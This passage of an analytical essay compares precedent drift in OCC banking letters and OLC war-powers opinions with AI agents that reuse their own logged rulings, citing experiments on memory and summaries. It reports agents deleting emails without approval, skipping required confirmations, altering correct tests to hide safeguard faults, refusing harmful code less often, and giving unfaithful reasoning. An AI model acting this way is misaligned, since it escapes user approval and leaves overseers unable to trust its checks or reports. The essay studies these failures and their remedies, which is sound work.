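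### How the ruling on shares became public

The OCC had not meant to publish its ruling on shares. In December 1999, in Letter 878, it had let banks buy investments normally closed to them to hedge what they owed under employee pay plans. Bankers told GAO that they thought the same analysis would cover shares, and lawyers for two banks telephoned the OCC that month. (A pending change in the rules on affiliates, which might have made their existing hedges more expensive, was another reason.)

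The OCC settled the legal question in an internal memorandum of 13 July 2000. A week later it started giving banks oral approval, and told examiners not to distribute the memorandum outside the agency. In September James Leach, chairman of the House banking committee, objected, and the reply to him became Letter 892.

The OCC told GAO that the ruling concerned only a few banks and that it did not want to encourage others. In the letter, the OCC said it had not issued "a generally applicable legal interpretation". Within two years, it cited that letter as authority in Letter 937. GAO recommended that the OCC publish its interpretations of the clause, partly because the FDIC usually relies on them when it decides what state banks may do with securities. The OCC agreed.

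The published letters still had gaps. Letter 937 cites five letters that it marks as unpublished. Under a 2006 letter, the OCC let a bank add new commodities by writing to its examiner and waiting for a written non-objection, so some later steps may not have produced a numbered letter.

By 2020 the letters had become a nuisance to banks as well. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2020) described banks that had to get a new legal opinion even when an earlier letter addressed the same question. It was also unclear which facts in a letter mattered. In a 2013 letter, the OCC let a bank buy a stake in an energy project to receive its tax credits. The bank had mentioned that none of its US affiliates traded energy. Nobody knew whether this was a condition, which in the reason model would make it part of the stated reason. If it was, many other banks could not rely on the letter.

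In June 2020 the OCC proposed to replace much of this with a formal rule. The proposal would let banks deal in derivatives on "any" asset for their customers, within limits, and notify their examiners instead of asking permission. It would also let them own stakes in tax-credit projects if the deal met a fixed list of conditions. When the OCC finished the rule that December, it still described such a stake as the "functional equivalent" of a loan. The rulemaking finally let the public comment on the general rule, though banks had been acting on many parts of it for years.

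### Crypto-assets and trust charters

Meanwhile, the OCC started a new series of letters. In July 2020, in Letter 1170, it let banks hold the cryptographic keys that control customers' crypto-assets. It called this a modern form of safekeeping and cited a 1998 approval that had let a bank store encryption keys. In September it let banks take deposits of the reserves behind stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. In January 2021 it let banks use stablecoins for payments, reasoning that they were a new technology for an old service.

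After a change of president, the OCC slowed this down without withdrawing the earlier letters. Letter 1179 (November 2021) required banks to get written non-objection from their supervisors before starting any of these activities. Letter 1183 removed that requirement in March 2025, under another president. Later that year, the OCC also allowed banks to buy and sell crypto-assets in their custody on a customer's instructions (Letter 1184, May), own small amounts to pay network fees (Letter 1186, November), and buy crypto-assets from one customer to sell immediately to another (Letter 1188, December).

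The crypto-asset opinions resemble the derivatives opinions, which also moved from serving customers to treating ownership of an asset as incidental. The move from matched oil swaps to owning shares took thirteen years, while the move from storing keys to owning crypto-assets took a little over five, more than three of them under the stricter procedure. However, banks may own only small amounts of crypto-assets to pay fees.

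The dispute over trust charters is about who may be a bank. A national trust bank looks after other people's assets and normally takes no insured deposits. The OCC granted three of these charters to digital currency companies in early 2021, according to Gibson Dunn's *The U.S. Comptroller of the Currency Nominee and Her Writings* (2021). In December 2025, it conditionally approved five more applications from crypto and digital-asset firms. Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund (2026), a campaign group, objected that the statute covers only specified fiduciary work, such as managing or holding funds for a customer's benefit. The OCC can point to a provision that refers to a trust company's operations "and activities related thereto", and "related" may be read as broadly as "incidental" was.

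Menand and Ricks object more broadly to giving bank charters to companies that take no deposits. Because they see the powers clause as part of a corporate charter, they would apply the old rule that courts read an ambiguous charter against the corporation. The OCC has generally read ambiguities in the banks' favor.

State regulators have made a similar argument in court. In 2019 a federal judge in New York agreed with them that the business of banking requires deposits, but an appeals court dismissed the case in 2021 because the OCC had not yet chartered a bank that would harm the state. If a court reaches the question, the OCC can no longer count on deference to any reasonable reading of the law, because the Supreme Court ended that deference in Loper Bright.

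Congress has sometimes limited the OCC's expansion of bank powers and sometimes supported it. In 2010 it ordered banks to move many commodity and share swaps into separate affiliates, but it repealed most of that order in 2014. In 2021, Gibson Dunn notes, Congress voided an OCC rule on which company counts as the "true lender" when a bank lends through a technology firm. In 2025 it passed a stablecoin law that gave the OCC an express role in licensing issuers, so part of the new business no longer depends on the OCC's reading of a Civil War statute.

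### When an attack is not a war

The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander in chief. Just Security's *Congress, the President, and the Use of Military Force in Venezuela* explains that the Office of Legal Counsel reconciles these powers by allowing a president to use force without Congress if it serves an important national interest and if the expected "nature, scope, and duration" of the fighting fall short of war. Neither test appears in the Constitution. The Office drew them first from earlier presidents' practice, treated as a historical gloss on the text, and then from its own opinions.

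| Opinion | Main interests | Why the president could act alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1980, Iran | Rescuing American hostages | Many earlier presidents had protected Americans abroad |
| 1992, Somalia | Protecting Americans there; making UN resolutions effective | Similar practice, including the Korean War |
| 1994, Haiti | Restoring the elected government | Limited nature, scope and duration; Haiti's lawful government consented |
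| 1995, Bosnia | Peace in the region; NATO's credibility | The Haiti test, applied to about 20,000 peacekeepers |
| 2011, Libya | Regional stability; the UN's credibility | No prolonged, substantial fighting that put US troops at significant risk |
| 2018, Syria | Regional stability; a humanitarian crisis; deterring chemical weapons | Brief air strikes on three sites |

In the Haiti opinion, the Office relied on the limited scale of the operation, a provision that Congress had recently passed about Haiti, and the structure of the War Powers Resolution, a 1973 law on unauthorized fighting. The argument about scale was the most useful later, though some of the facts that had supported it were missing in later cases. Libya's government had not consented to the bombing in 2011, but the UN Security Council had authorized force. In Syria in 2018, the United States had neither the government's consent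 nor the Council's authorization.

The list of interests grew too, from protecting Americans to preserving the credibility of international organizations and deterring chemical weapons. Just Security cites Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith's view that the concept has become very broad. Marty Lederman, another legal scholar, would limit it to the kinds of significant interest that have historically supported unilateral action, which would at least give the Office a reason to refuse.

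The Office sometimes claimed less power for the president than it had in earlier opinions. Two weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it recognized hardly any limit on the president's power to respond, but in its later Libya opinion it accepted that a large enough operation might need approval from Congress.

### The Venezuela opinion

On 3 January 2026 US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the Office had approved the operation in an opinion dated 23 December 2025. The Justice Department released a heavily redacted version on 13 January (Pompilio, *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela*, 2026). The Office discussed drug trafficking and concluded that the attack would not be a war in the constitutional sense. According to JURIST, Assistant Attorney General Elliot Gaiser,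 who drafted the opinion, used the Office's established framework (*US Justice Department discloses internal memorandum on capture of Maduro*, 2026).

The framework now covered the removal of a head of state, which could easily start a long conflict, so the second test depended on a forecast. WTOP's *Trump administration lawyers blessed US operation to remove Maduro from power* (2026) quotes the Office as saying it had been "assured" that there was no contingency plan for a substantial and sustained operation, or for occupying Venezuela if Maduro's removal caused unrest. A weakness of this test is that a government could satisfy it by not planning for what might go wrong. The Office added that a lawful order to carry out the operation would not make every use of force in it lawful.

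The opinion also seems to rest on an older precedent about arrests. In 1980 the Office had advised that the FBI could not seize a fugitive in a foreign country without that country's consent. In 1989 it reversed itself, concluding that a president could order such arrests even if they violated international law. Unnamed sources told KION that the new opinion took the 1989 conclusion as given, and that the only remaining question was whether domestic law constrained the president.

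None of these war powers opinions ended in a refusal. This is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because a president who expects a refusal may never ask for a written opinion.

### How often the Office departs from its opinions

In a 2010 article, the law professor Trevor Morrison examined how the opinions the Office had published since the late 1970s treated earlier ones, and found that open departures were uncommon. Attorneys general were already arguing in the nineteenth century for following their predecessors' opinions. Columbia Law School's *The Role of Precedent in the Office of Legal Counsel* (2010) quotes Morrison as saying that the Office's opinions "often represent the final word", because many of the questions it answers will never reach a court.

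That is reassuring about continuity but is weak evidence against drift. The Office approved the strikes on Libya without overruling its Haiti opinion, and those on Syria without overruling its Libya opinion. Each time, it followed the earlier opinion in a case that a more cautious lawyer might have distinguished. A count of open departures also leaves out opinions that stayed secret.

### Publication, challenge and reversal

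Both offices depend on facts supplied by whoever wants permission. The OCC's letters repeatedly use phrases like "the Bank represents", and the Venezuela opinion similarly relied on assurances. The OCC can send an examiner to check whether a bank is keeping its promises, but the Office of Legal Counsel has nobody comparable to send to the Pentagon.

The OCC now publishes many of its letters, with the banks' names removed. The Office of Legal Counsel publishes more selectively. In autumn 2025 it reportedly issued an opinion approving strikes on boats suspected of carrying drugs. Just Security noted that the government had not released the opinion as of January 2026. Executive Functions' *Does It Matter That the Administration Prepared a Legal Opinion on Venezuela?* reported that only members of Congress had seen it and that they disagreed along party lines about its quality.

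People who lose business to banks can sue the OCC. An investment industry group challenged its approval of a deposit linked to share prices and lost in 1995, and insurance agents won the crop insurance case five years later. Challenging a president's use of force is much harder. When 31 members of Congress sued over the bombing of Kosovo, the courts held that they had no standing. Congress can vote to end a conflict, but President Trump vetoed such resolutions on Yemen in 2019 and on Iran in 2020. The Office's advice does not always bind the president, although Just Security says the executive branch considers it binding. In 2011 President Obama rejected the acting head's view that the bombing of Libya counted as "hostilities" under the War Powers Resolution.

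Both offices have reversed themselves. In 1995 the OCC let banks trade copper. It withdrew this permission by formal rule in 2016, after a Senate investigation into banks' commodity holdings. The OCC (2015) had also tightened its limit on the physical commodities that banks could keep as hedges. The Office of Legal Counsel withdrew an opinion on the interrogation of prisoners in 2004, soon after the press published it. Outsiders were paying close attention shortly before the reversal in at least the copper and interrogation cases.

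Earlier opinions probably sped up the OCC's rulings. Bank lawyers could see from Letter 878 what to ask for next, and the OCC could cite Letter 1039 as authority in the letter it issued two days later. Customer demand and competition were also pushing banks to seek broader powers, so it's hard to say how much the earlier opinions contributed. The Office of Legal Counsel broadened its tests with only a handful of opinions over several decades, which suggests that drift doesn't require a large archive.

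The archive did more to make the changes visible, but only to people who read many opinions together. Omarova could reconstruct the derivatives series because so much of it was written down, yet she found that this part of banking law had gone largely unnoticed for two decades. Computers make this kind of reading easier. *Political Threads in Legal Tapestry* applies machine learning to 12,879 pages of the Office of Legal Counsel's opinions from 1934 to 2022, looking for signs of partisanship and ideology. A similar search could show when an old limit stopped appearing in new opinions, if those opinions are in the archive.

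## Whether AI agents that reuse their own rulings speed up the change

The OCC took two days to cite Letter 1039 as authority for Letter 1040. An AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks with little supervision, could cite its own ruling seconds after making it.

Suppose the port charity's trustees let an agent decide grant requests. The agent keeps a precedent log, which is a stored record of its earlier interpretations that it searches when it decides again. The process is a loop:

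1. A request arrives that the charter doesn't clearly settle, such as the one from dockers who still earn decent wages but may soon lose their jobs.
2. The agent reads the charter and settles on a meaning, perhaps that preventing poverty counts as relieving it.
3. It writes the facts, the decision and the reason into the log.
4. When the next request arrives, software finds the log entries most like it and gives them to the model along with the charter.
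5. The agent decides and adds another entry, which later searches may find.

The search in step 4 often turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar numbers, and picks the closest entries. The closest entry may describe very similar people but lack the one fact that decided the earlier case.

Caputo compares AI models with judges, whose stated reasons inform whoever decides next, and treats a model's training data as the counterpart of precedent. If a company trained its next model on the old one's log, the precedents would become part of the new model, where nobody could easily look them up or delete them one at a time.

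Some agents can already keep a record of this kind. Anthropic offers developers a memory tool that lets an agent read and write files across sessions, and *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) used it in experiments on Claude models. The files can hold anything, so they become a precedent log only if the agent records its interpretations there and relies on them later.

### How a recorded decision affects the next one

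Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing step 4 in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*. They gave a language model a written policy, a request and three past cases, and told it to apply the written criteria. The policies were paraphrases of nine real ones, including the refund rules of Steam, an online game store. All 65 requests were close calls. When the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash saw no past cases, it approved each request on some tries and denied it on others.

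Each past case was a near-copy of the new request, with a few details changed so that the policy called for either approval or denial. The researchers then changed only the decisions recorded on the past cases. The table shows how often DeepSeek approved the request.

| Decision recorded on the past cases | Past cases that deserved approval | Past cases that deserved denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44% | 74% |
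| None | 33% | 59% |
| Deny | 6% | 29% |

Changing "deny" to "approve" raised approval by 42 points on average. On policies the researchers invented, the same change raised it by 31 to 54 points in three models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5.

The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect, making approval less likely. DeepSeek approved 44% of requests when it saw three well-founded approvals, compared with 55% when it saw no past cases, though the lookup itself may explain part of that difference. The facts may have this effect because a customer who has played a game for three hours looks like a weak candidate for a refund beside three customers who stayed under the two-hour limit.

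Mistaken approvals had the largest effect in the applicant's favour, and mistaken refusals had the largest effect against. In a log like this, errors tend to produce more errors in the same direction. At an organization like the port charity, where most mistakes are approvals, the log would lead to a broader reading of the charter.

Past rulings had much less effect on requests that differed from the ones they decided. When the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, changing their recorded decisions moved approval by 9 points instead of 43, and the 9 was barely distinguishable from zero. Changing the decisions in these past cases also made no difference to requests that DeepSeek always denied on its own. A refund desk that gets thousands of requests differing in one or two details is therefore more exposed to this effect than a charity whose requests have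 little in common.

The model received the written policy every time. Even if an organization includes its charter in every prompt, the recorded decisions may still influence the agent more than the charter does.

### When a correct decision leads to a wrong one

The errors in that experiment started with false records. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* that a correct decision can also cause a later violation. They studied small models acting as guards on a user's device. A larger model in the cloud sends requests, and the guard carries out each one, skips it or asks the user.

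In one task the guard clears out old files but must keep any under legal hold, because lawyers still need them. The instructions don't state this rule, so the guard has to infer it from the file's label. Each session has ten files, and the seventh is always under hold. The researchers ran every session in two versions that differed only in the third file, which was an ordinary file in the first version. In the second, it had been under hold until the legal department released it, so the guard was right to delete it. If the guard deletes the seventh file more often in the second version, the third file must be the cause.

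The researchers ran similar pairs for refunds and software packages. In all 13 models, from nine developers, the guard broke the rule more often after the released item. The most affected model, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, left the restricted item alone in 94.5% of sessions after an ordinary item but in only 47.1% after a released one. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate fell from 99.5% to 76.6%. Seed-OSS-36B was the least affected, going from no violations to four in 1,536 sessions. These figures come from the sampling settings that produced the largest effect for each model. At the settings common to all the models, Seed-OSS-36B and Qwen3.8-27B committed no violations in either version.

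To find out why, the researchers took sessions in which the guard had released the third item, changed that release to a skip, and had the model decide again about the seventh item. The model became more likely to skip the seventh. The same edit to an ordinary item had about a fifth of the effect. When the researchers instead wrote each item's status beside it, the original effect shrank by at least 87% in every model they tested. The guards seem to have repeated their earlier action without checking whether the new item's restriction still applied.

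This is a failure to distinguish. The third file was deleted because the legal department had released it, but the guard behaved as though the reason were just the file's legal-hold label. The port charity's trustees made the same kind of mistake when they left "people who work in the port" out of the minutes. One precedent was enough for the guards to make this mistake, and three more had little further effect.

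As a remedy, the researchers recorded how Qwen3.8-27B, one of the least affected models, handled sessions that contained both a released item and a restricted one, and trained eleven of the other models to give the same replies at the key decisions. On new examples of the same tasks, the trained models left the restricted item alone at least 99.9% of the time after a released one, and they still released the items they should. The remedy also worked for most of the models on two kinds of task absent from the training. Training on both kinds of item mattered, because when the researchers left out the released ones, one model, granite-4.2-8B, became less safe than it had been without this training.

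They also tried having the same model judge each release again without its history. This removed the effect in six of seven models, but the guards then asked the user for help more often. The equivalent for a charter would be a fresh reading, made without access to the precedent log.

The experiment covers single sessions of small models, mostly with step-by-step reasoning switched off. A legal hold is also easier to check than a charter, because the legal department has either released the file or not. No similar label could settle whether port dockers who are about to lose their jobs are poor.

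### What happens when agents store their own work

A precedent log also grows, and its later entries depend on earlier ones. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this with three agents: one that answered questions about health records, one that planned a car's path and one that identified attacks on networks. Each agent retrieved similar past tasks before starting a new one, and it copied the earlier output more closely when the tasks were more alike. The table shows how often the agents succeeded under four rules about what to store.

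| What the agent added to its memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Work that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Work that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

To isolate the effect of copied errors in the driving task, the researchers kept the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's stored answers with correct ones. The gap between the two versions widened as the agent worked when it had stored everything, but closed with the strictest filter.

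An organization cannot use that filter on its charter, because there is no answer key. It could have another model approve each entry, but this made the driving agent perform worse than if it had stored nothing, although it helped a great deal with health records. Most of these experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model now well out of date, so the percentages matter less than the order of the rows.

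Stored experience can also weaken unrelated rules. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent draw lessons from three rounds of ordinary software repairs. The share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4% before the repairs to 54.4% when it could see those lessons. Telling the agent to treat the memories only as reference raised the share to 66.9%.

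Larger and newer models have the problem too. In one of Liang and colleagues' experiments, a user doing a minor coding chore told the agent to stop asking for confirmation, and the agent wrote itself a note. In a later session, the agent faced a simulated high-stakes task, such as changing where a large payment goes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without the necessary check in 66% to 81% of those sessions, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%. Without notes, both did so less than 1% of the time. A model that graded 599 such notes rated 93% of them broader than the user's instruction.

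Memory made agents stricter in another of these experiments. After users complained that earlier feedback had missed their errors, the agents wrote notes about being rigorous, and four of five Claude models then reported flaws in 46% to 65% of sound arguments. Without the notes, none did so more than 4% of the time. An agent's log could therefore narrow a charter if the complaints come from people who want it narrower.

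There is less evidence from real use. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 incidents from two public databases by type of failure. In 56, an agent's behaviour drifted over repeated use. In 44, authority granted for one purpose spread to other purposes, and 28 of those involved agents acting largely on their own. Some incidents may fall under both types. The researchers warn that the counts show how many incidents were reported, not how common the failures are.

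One of the incidents looks a lot like the port charity case. Over three weeks, customers talked a Claude agent running an office vending business into cutting prices, giving away stock and buying a live fish, until the business went broke. The customers had an incentive to ask for lower prices but not higher ones.

### Forty decisions a year or forty an hour

These studies cover single decisions, single sessions, a few weeks, or long runs of tasks with known answers. None followed an organization's charter for years, so a claim about speed has to rest partly on arithmetic.

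In the earlier drift model, each decision pushes the reading 0.01 further from its baseline, and the weight on the text, $w$, is the share of the gap that each decision closes. Suppose a board makes 40 decisions a year and an agent makes 40 an hour. In an eight-hour day, the agent makes as many decisions as the board does in eight years.

| Weight on the text ($w$) | Gap after 40 decisions (board: a year; agent: an hour) | Gap after 320 decisions (board: eight years; agent: a day) | Where the gap levels off |
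|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 3.20 | never |

If the text has any weight above zero, making more decisions brings the reading to its final distance from the text sooner but doesn't increase that distance. An agent that gives the charter a weight of 0.1 ends up as far from the text as a board with the same habits would. If they give the text no weight, the board takes two and a half years to reach a gap of 1, at which an informed outsider would call the reading plainly wrong, and the agent takes two and a half hours.

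The weight on the text may depend on how fast decisions are made, because many of the checks on a board follow the calendar. Members meet once a year, auditors visit, and trustees retire. If the agent works 250 days a year, a yearly review comes after 80,000 of its decisions, compared with 40 of the board's, so the same review corrects far less per decision. This seems the best reason to expect faster change from agents, and it would apply even if an agent's judgment were as good as a trustee's.

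The figure of 80,000 overstates the danger, though, because most requests are routine and need no interpretation. If one in a hundred is unclear, the agent faces 800 unclear requests a year, still twenty times as many as a board that receives 40 requests, all unclear. Deciding faster also doesn't bring in more applicants. If only 40 people a year write to the port charity, the agent will make only 40 decisions.

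Speed can also help with correction. An agent needs only a second call to the model to get a fresh reading of the charter, whereas a board would have to find new trustees for every grant. A second call is practical for every unclear case, and the experiment with the guards suggests that the main drawback would be more questions for the staff.

### Many copies of one model

Gennaioli and Shleifer argued that biased judges can still improve the law, but their argument relies on the judges having different biases. It therefore applies less well to a thousand copies of one model, which share most of their biases.

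A standard formula shows what this costs. Suppose each decision has a typical error $\sigma$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of any two copies, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. The typical error in the average of $n$ decisions is then

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

Averaging the decisions of a thousand independent deciders reduces the error to about 3% of a single decider's. With a thousand copies whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, about 71% remains, and adding another million copies hardly helps. An organization that defends a reading by citing a thousand consistent decisions by its agent therefore has much less support than a thousand independent decisions would provide.

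Copies of an agent may also share a log, so when one copy records a mistaken ruling, every other copy can retrieve it for its next case. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, warns that legal doctrine could become "increasingly centralized and brittle" as AI agents take on legal roles, and a shared log is one way that could happen.

Using models from several companies would help only partly. All 13 models in Tian and colleagues' study erred in the same direction after a released item, and all three in Yao and colleagues' study followed the recorded decisions. But the size of the effect ranged from 0.3 to 47.5 points in the guard study, so an organization could learn a lot by testing several models on its own borderline cases before choosing one.

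A bias can also spread when one model learns from another. Tian and colleagues trained three models on the actions of Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, the most affected guard. Before the training, the three models left the restricted item alone after a released one in 73% to 82% of sessions. Afterward, they did so in fewer than 40%, and they also broke the rule in sessions without a released item.

### When a log keeps a reading steady

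An agent's reading might vary more without a log. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) reports that language models give unstable answers about what legal texts mean, and that changing the format of a question can lead to a wildly different conclusion. An agent that read the port charity's charter afresh each time might help the dockers from the village on Monday and turn away their neighbours on Tuesday because someone had redesigned the form. If the agent retrieved Monday's decision, it would at least give the neighbours the same answer.

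Past decisions can also be better guides than general rules. Yao and colleagues cite work by Chen and Zhang, who found that in most of the communities they studied, precedents brought a model's decisions closer to the right answers than high-level rules did. This is plausible for charters too, since "relieve poverty" gives an agent very little guidance and ten well-chosen examples would give it much more.

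A log could also help with applicants who keep trying. Tian and colleagues sent a guard the same request ten times, each in a new session with no memory of the others. When the guard was Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, it released the restricted item at least once in 18% of cases if the session contained no released look-alike, and in 75% if it contained one. A log that stored the first refusal might have prevented some of those releases, although the study did not test a log.

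Models may also follow precedent more strictly than people do. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, while sympathy did not. Professional judges showed the opposite pattern. Posner and Saran tried to prompt the model to decide more like the judges, but failed.

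This supports the idea that an agent would keep to a limit that a board might abandon in response to a moving story. At the port charity, trustees gave way partly because the dockers from the village had had hard luck. However, the experiment used court precedents rather than the model's own log, and GPT-4o is now an old model. An agent that follows precedents closely will also preserve a mistaken reading as reliably as a sound one.

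An agent's log of past rulings can keep the charter's meaning stable or change it, and the result seems to depend mainly on who checks the entries. If the trustees decide the first fifty unclear cases themselves, write careful reasons, and let the agent retrieve only those rulings, the agent has a fixed set of examples and cannot build on its own mistakes. It would send unclear cases unlike any of the fifty back to the trustees. If the agent stores everything it decides, the trustees have less work, but nothing prevents the agent from building on its mistakes.

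### Drift, or an early mistake that stays

An agent can also misread the charter in its first week and copy that reading in every later decision. Critics who discover the error years later might call it drift, even though the reading never changed.

The drift model can represent both a repeated early error and a gradual drift. For example, two agents might both give no weight to the text. The first makes an error of 0.3 in its first ruling and repeats it exactly. The second starts with the correct reading and moves 0.01 away from it with each decision. After 30 decisions both are 0.3 from the baseline, and an auditor who tested them only then could not tell them apart. After 90, the first is still 0.3 away and the second is 0.9 away. An auditor therefore needs tests on at least two dates to tell which problem an organization has.

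Several of the experiments look more like an early mistake than like drift. Shao and colleagues ran a customer-service agent through 100 rounds of conversation and tested it on ten requests after every ten rounds. It behaved safely until the test at round 60, when its safety collapsed. Shortly before that test, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it began to associate refunds with good ratings. This was a single scenario with few test requests, but it fits the finding that one released item was enough to mislead the guards.

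Liang and colleagues found a mixture of immediate change and gradual drift. Their agents repaired outdated software tests, as they should have, and kept notes on the procedure. The researchers then gave them correct tests that had caught a real fault in a security check or other safeguard. Claude Sonnet 5 altered the correct test to hide the fault in 54% of cases after one repair session and in 82% after ten. More than half of the change came from the first note, and the rest built up over the other nine sessions. Xiong and colleagues' driving agent is closer to drift, because its copied errors widened the gap as it worked.

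The equation's small, regular push may therefore describe agents poorly. Their readings of the charter might stay the same for long periods and then change suddenly when an unusual ruling enters the log. A series of these sudden changes could still greatly alter the charter's meaning. A ruling about port dockers would probably not lead an agent directly to approve the inland factory, because a recorded decision has little effect on dissimilar requests. But it could lead the agent to approve the village dockers, and that ruling could lead it to approve the shipyard's welders. This can happen only if people whose cases fall just outside the last approval keep applying, as the vending agent's customers did.

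The remedies also differ. To fix an early mistake, someone has to find the original entry and the later ones that copied it, since any copy left in the log can mislead whoever searches it next. When a reading has drifted, no single entry caused the change, and removing the most generous one makes little difference because similar entries support nearly the same result.

In either case the organization could have a model decide the old cases again. Yao and colleagues tested this by corrupting a quarter of the decisions in a store of past cases and having a model re-decide each retrieved case from its facts before the agent saw it. Without this step, corrupting decisions at random moved new decisions about 18 points toward the error, and corrupting the cases that the search was most likely to find moved them about 40 points. Re-deciding the cases reduced the shift to at most 10 points either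 way. It still fell short of the researchers' goal on the measure they had chosen in advance, because the checking model introduced its own errors.

Deleting entries that have led to poor results is riskier. It raised the health-record agent's success rate from 38.9% to 42.7% when Xiong and colleagues judged results against the correct answers. When they used a language model as the judge, the network agent's rate fell from 60.7% to 53.1% because the model sometimes threw out good examples.

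## Whether an agent's record hides the change or exposes it

Anyone who wants to trace a mistake to its first ruling, or have a model decide the old cases again, has to rely on the log for the facts of each case and the agent's reasons. A log can be unreliable about both, and the usual way of keeping it short makes this worse.

### What a summary leaves out

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When an agent's history nears that limit, software commonly replaces it with a summary written by a model, which engineers call compaction. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and told it not to act until they approved. The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction, when a scripted message told it to carry on, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100. In 28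 of those 30, the summary had omitted the instruction to wait.

Instructions like this limit how an agent does a task without changing the task. On average, the summarizers in the study kept only 17% of them. They did worst with instructions about how to reach an answer. An instruction to read the charter before the old rulings would be of this kind. In one set of histories, retention also depended on length, reaching about 90% at 10,000 tokens (a token is a short word or part of one) but falling as the histories grew towards 100,000.

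*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found a similar pattern in real coding sessions, where compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times as often as specifications of what to build. This is likely because summarizers prioritize what the agent needs to continue, and it can continue without a record of its limits.

Suppose the port charity's agent summarizes its log every month. The first ruling approves "a crane-licence course for dockers who live and work in the port and would otherwise lose their jobs". A month later this has become "retraining for port workers at risk", and by the third summary it is "protects livelihoods". The agent could lose the words "people who work in the port" just by summarizing, whereas the trustees took four decisions to lose them.

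As in the reason model, a ruling applies to more cases each time it loses a condition. This is true of refusals too, but when most of the log is approvals, the charter will permit more overall. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) adds that nobody can detect such errors from the summary alone, which is a good reason to keep the original entries.

Repeated summarizing can also strengthen a statement. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes mildly spicy food. One rewriting turns this into "likes spicy food", the next into "loves very spicy food", and the agent ends up recommending ghost pepper wings. The paper proposes keeping a working memory that the agent may rewrite and a log of the original events that it can only add to, and correcting the memory against the log at intervals. If each rewriting adds an error of at most $\epsilon$,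 then $T$ rewritings could add $T\epsilon$. With a correction every $N$ rewritings, the error stays below about $N\epsilon$, plus whatever the correction misses. Over 1,000 rewritings with a correction every 20, the limit is 50 times lower.

Lam and colleagues have not tested this theoretical argument, which depends on the corrections working. The corrections also protect only the wording of the rulings. If the port charity's original entries misread the charter, a correction would restore the misreading.

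### Records the agent may not be using

The agent may also pay little attention to a summary of the log. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared raw experience, a step-by-step record of an earlier task, with condensed experience, a lesson drawn from such records. They tampered with each kind to see whether the agent's performance changed. They shuffled the steps of raw records or swapped in records of unrelated tasks, and they garbled the condensed lessons or replaced them with irrelevant ones or strings of symbols.

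Across four agent designs and nine sets of tasks, tampering with raw records usually hurt performance badly, while tampering with the lessons condensed from experience usually made little difference. One design stored only lessons, so raw records could not have overshadowed them. Removing the lessons made this agent worse at using websites, but garbling them or replacing them with symbols had hardly any effect. The agent seems to have benefited from having some text in that part of the prompt, regardless of its content. Larger models did better overall but were also more sensitive to changes in raw records than to changes in lessons.

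The gap mostly disappeared on factual questions, because neither kind of experience mattered much when the model already knew enough to answer. On one such test, an agent scored 62 with its stored experience intact and between 63 and 65 under every form of tampering. Zhao and colleagues think agents neglect condensed lessons partly because the model already knows enough and partly because the lessons are vague. They also found that the agent's current task influenced its output far more than the lessons did.

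An auditor would rather read a page of principles than 800 rulings, but that page may be the part of the record that influences the agent least. This can't be assumed, because Liang and colleagues' agents, described earlier, changed their behaviour sharply after writing themselves short notes. Perhaps a note to stop asking for confirmation has more effect than a principle like "consider the applicant's circumstances" because it tells the agent exactly what to do. An organization can test whether the page influences its own agent by replacing the text with nonsense and checking whether the rulings change.

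### Reasons that did not decide the case

Keeping whole rulings avoids the problems of summaries, but the reason given in a ruling may not be the agent's actual reason. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) counts the step-by-step reasoning that models write before they answer as a faithful explanation only if it identifies every factor that affected the decision and correctly describes how those factors combined. Reasoning that fails this standard can still be persuasive.

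Recent models often fall short of this standard. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) classified the reasoning of three models on a task that required faithfulness to a source text. Claude Sonnet argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it in 65.1% of its reasoning overall, and in 96.7% on safety and social topics. GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the source without disclosing the departure. DeepSeek-V3's reasoning was faithful 81.3% of the time.

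Claude's kind of failure is the more worrying one for a precedent log. Someone reading the reasoning would see a responsible-looking argument about misinformation, and would have to check the original instruction to learn that the model had a different job. A moving argument for the welders in a log entry would look just as responsible to a reader who didn't check the port charity's charter.

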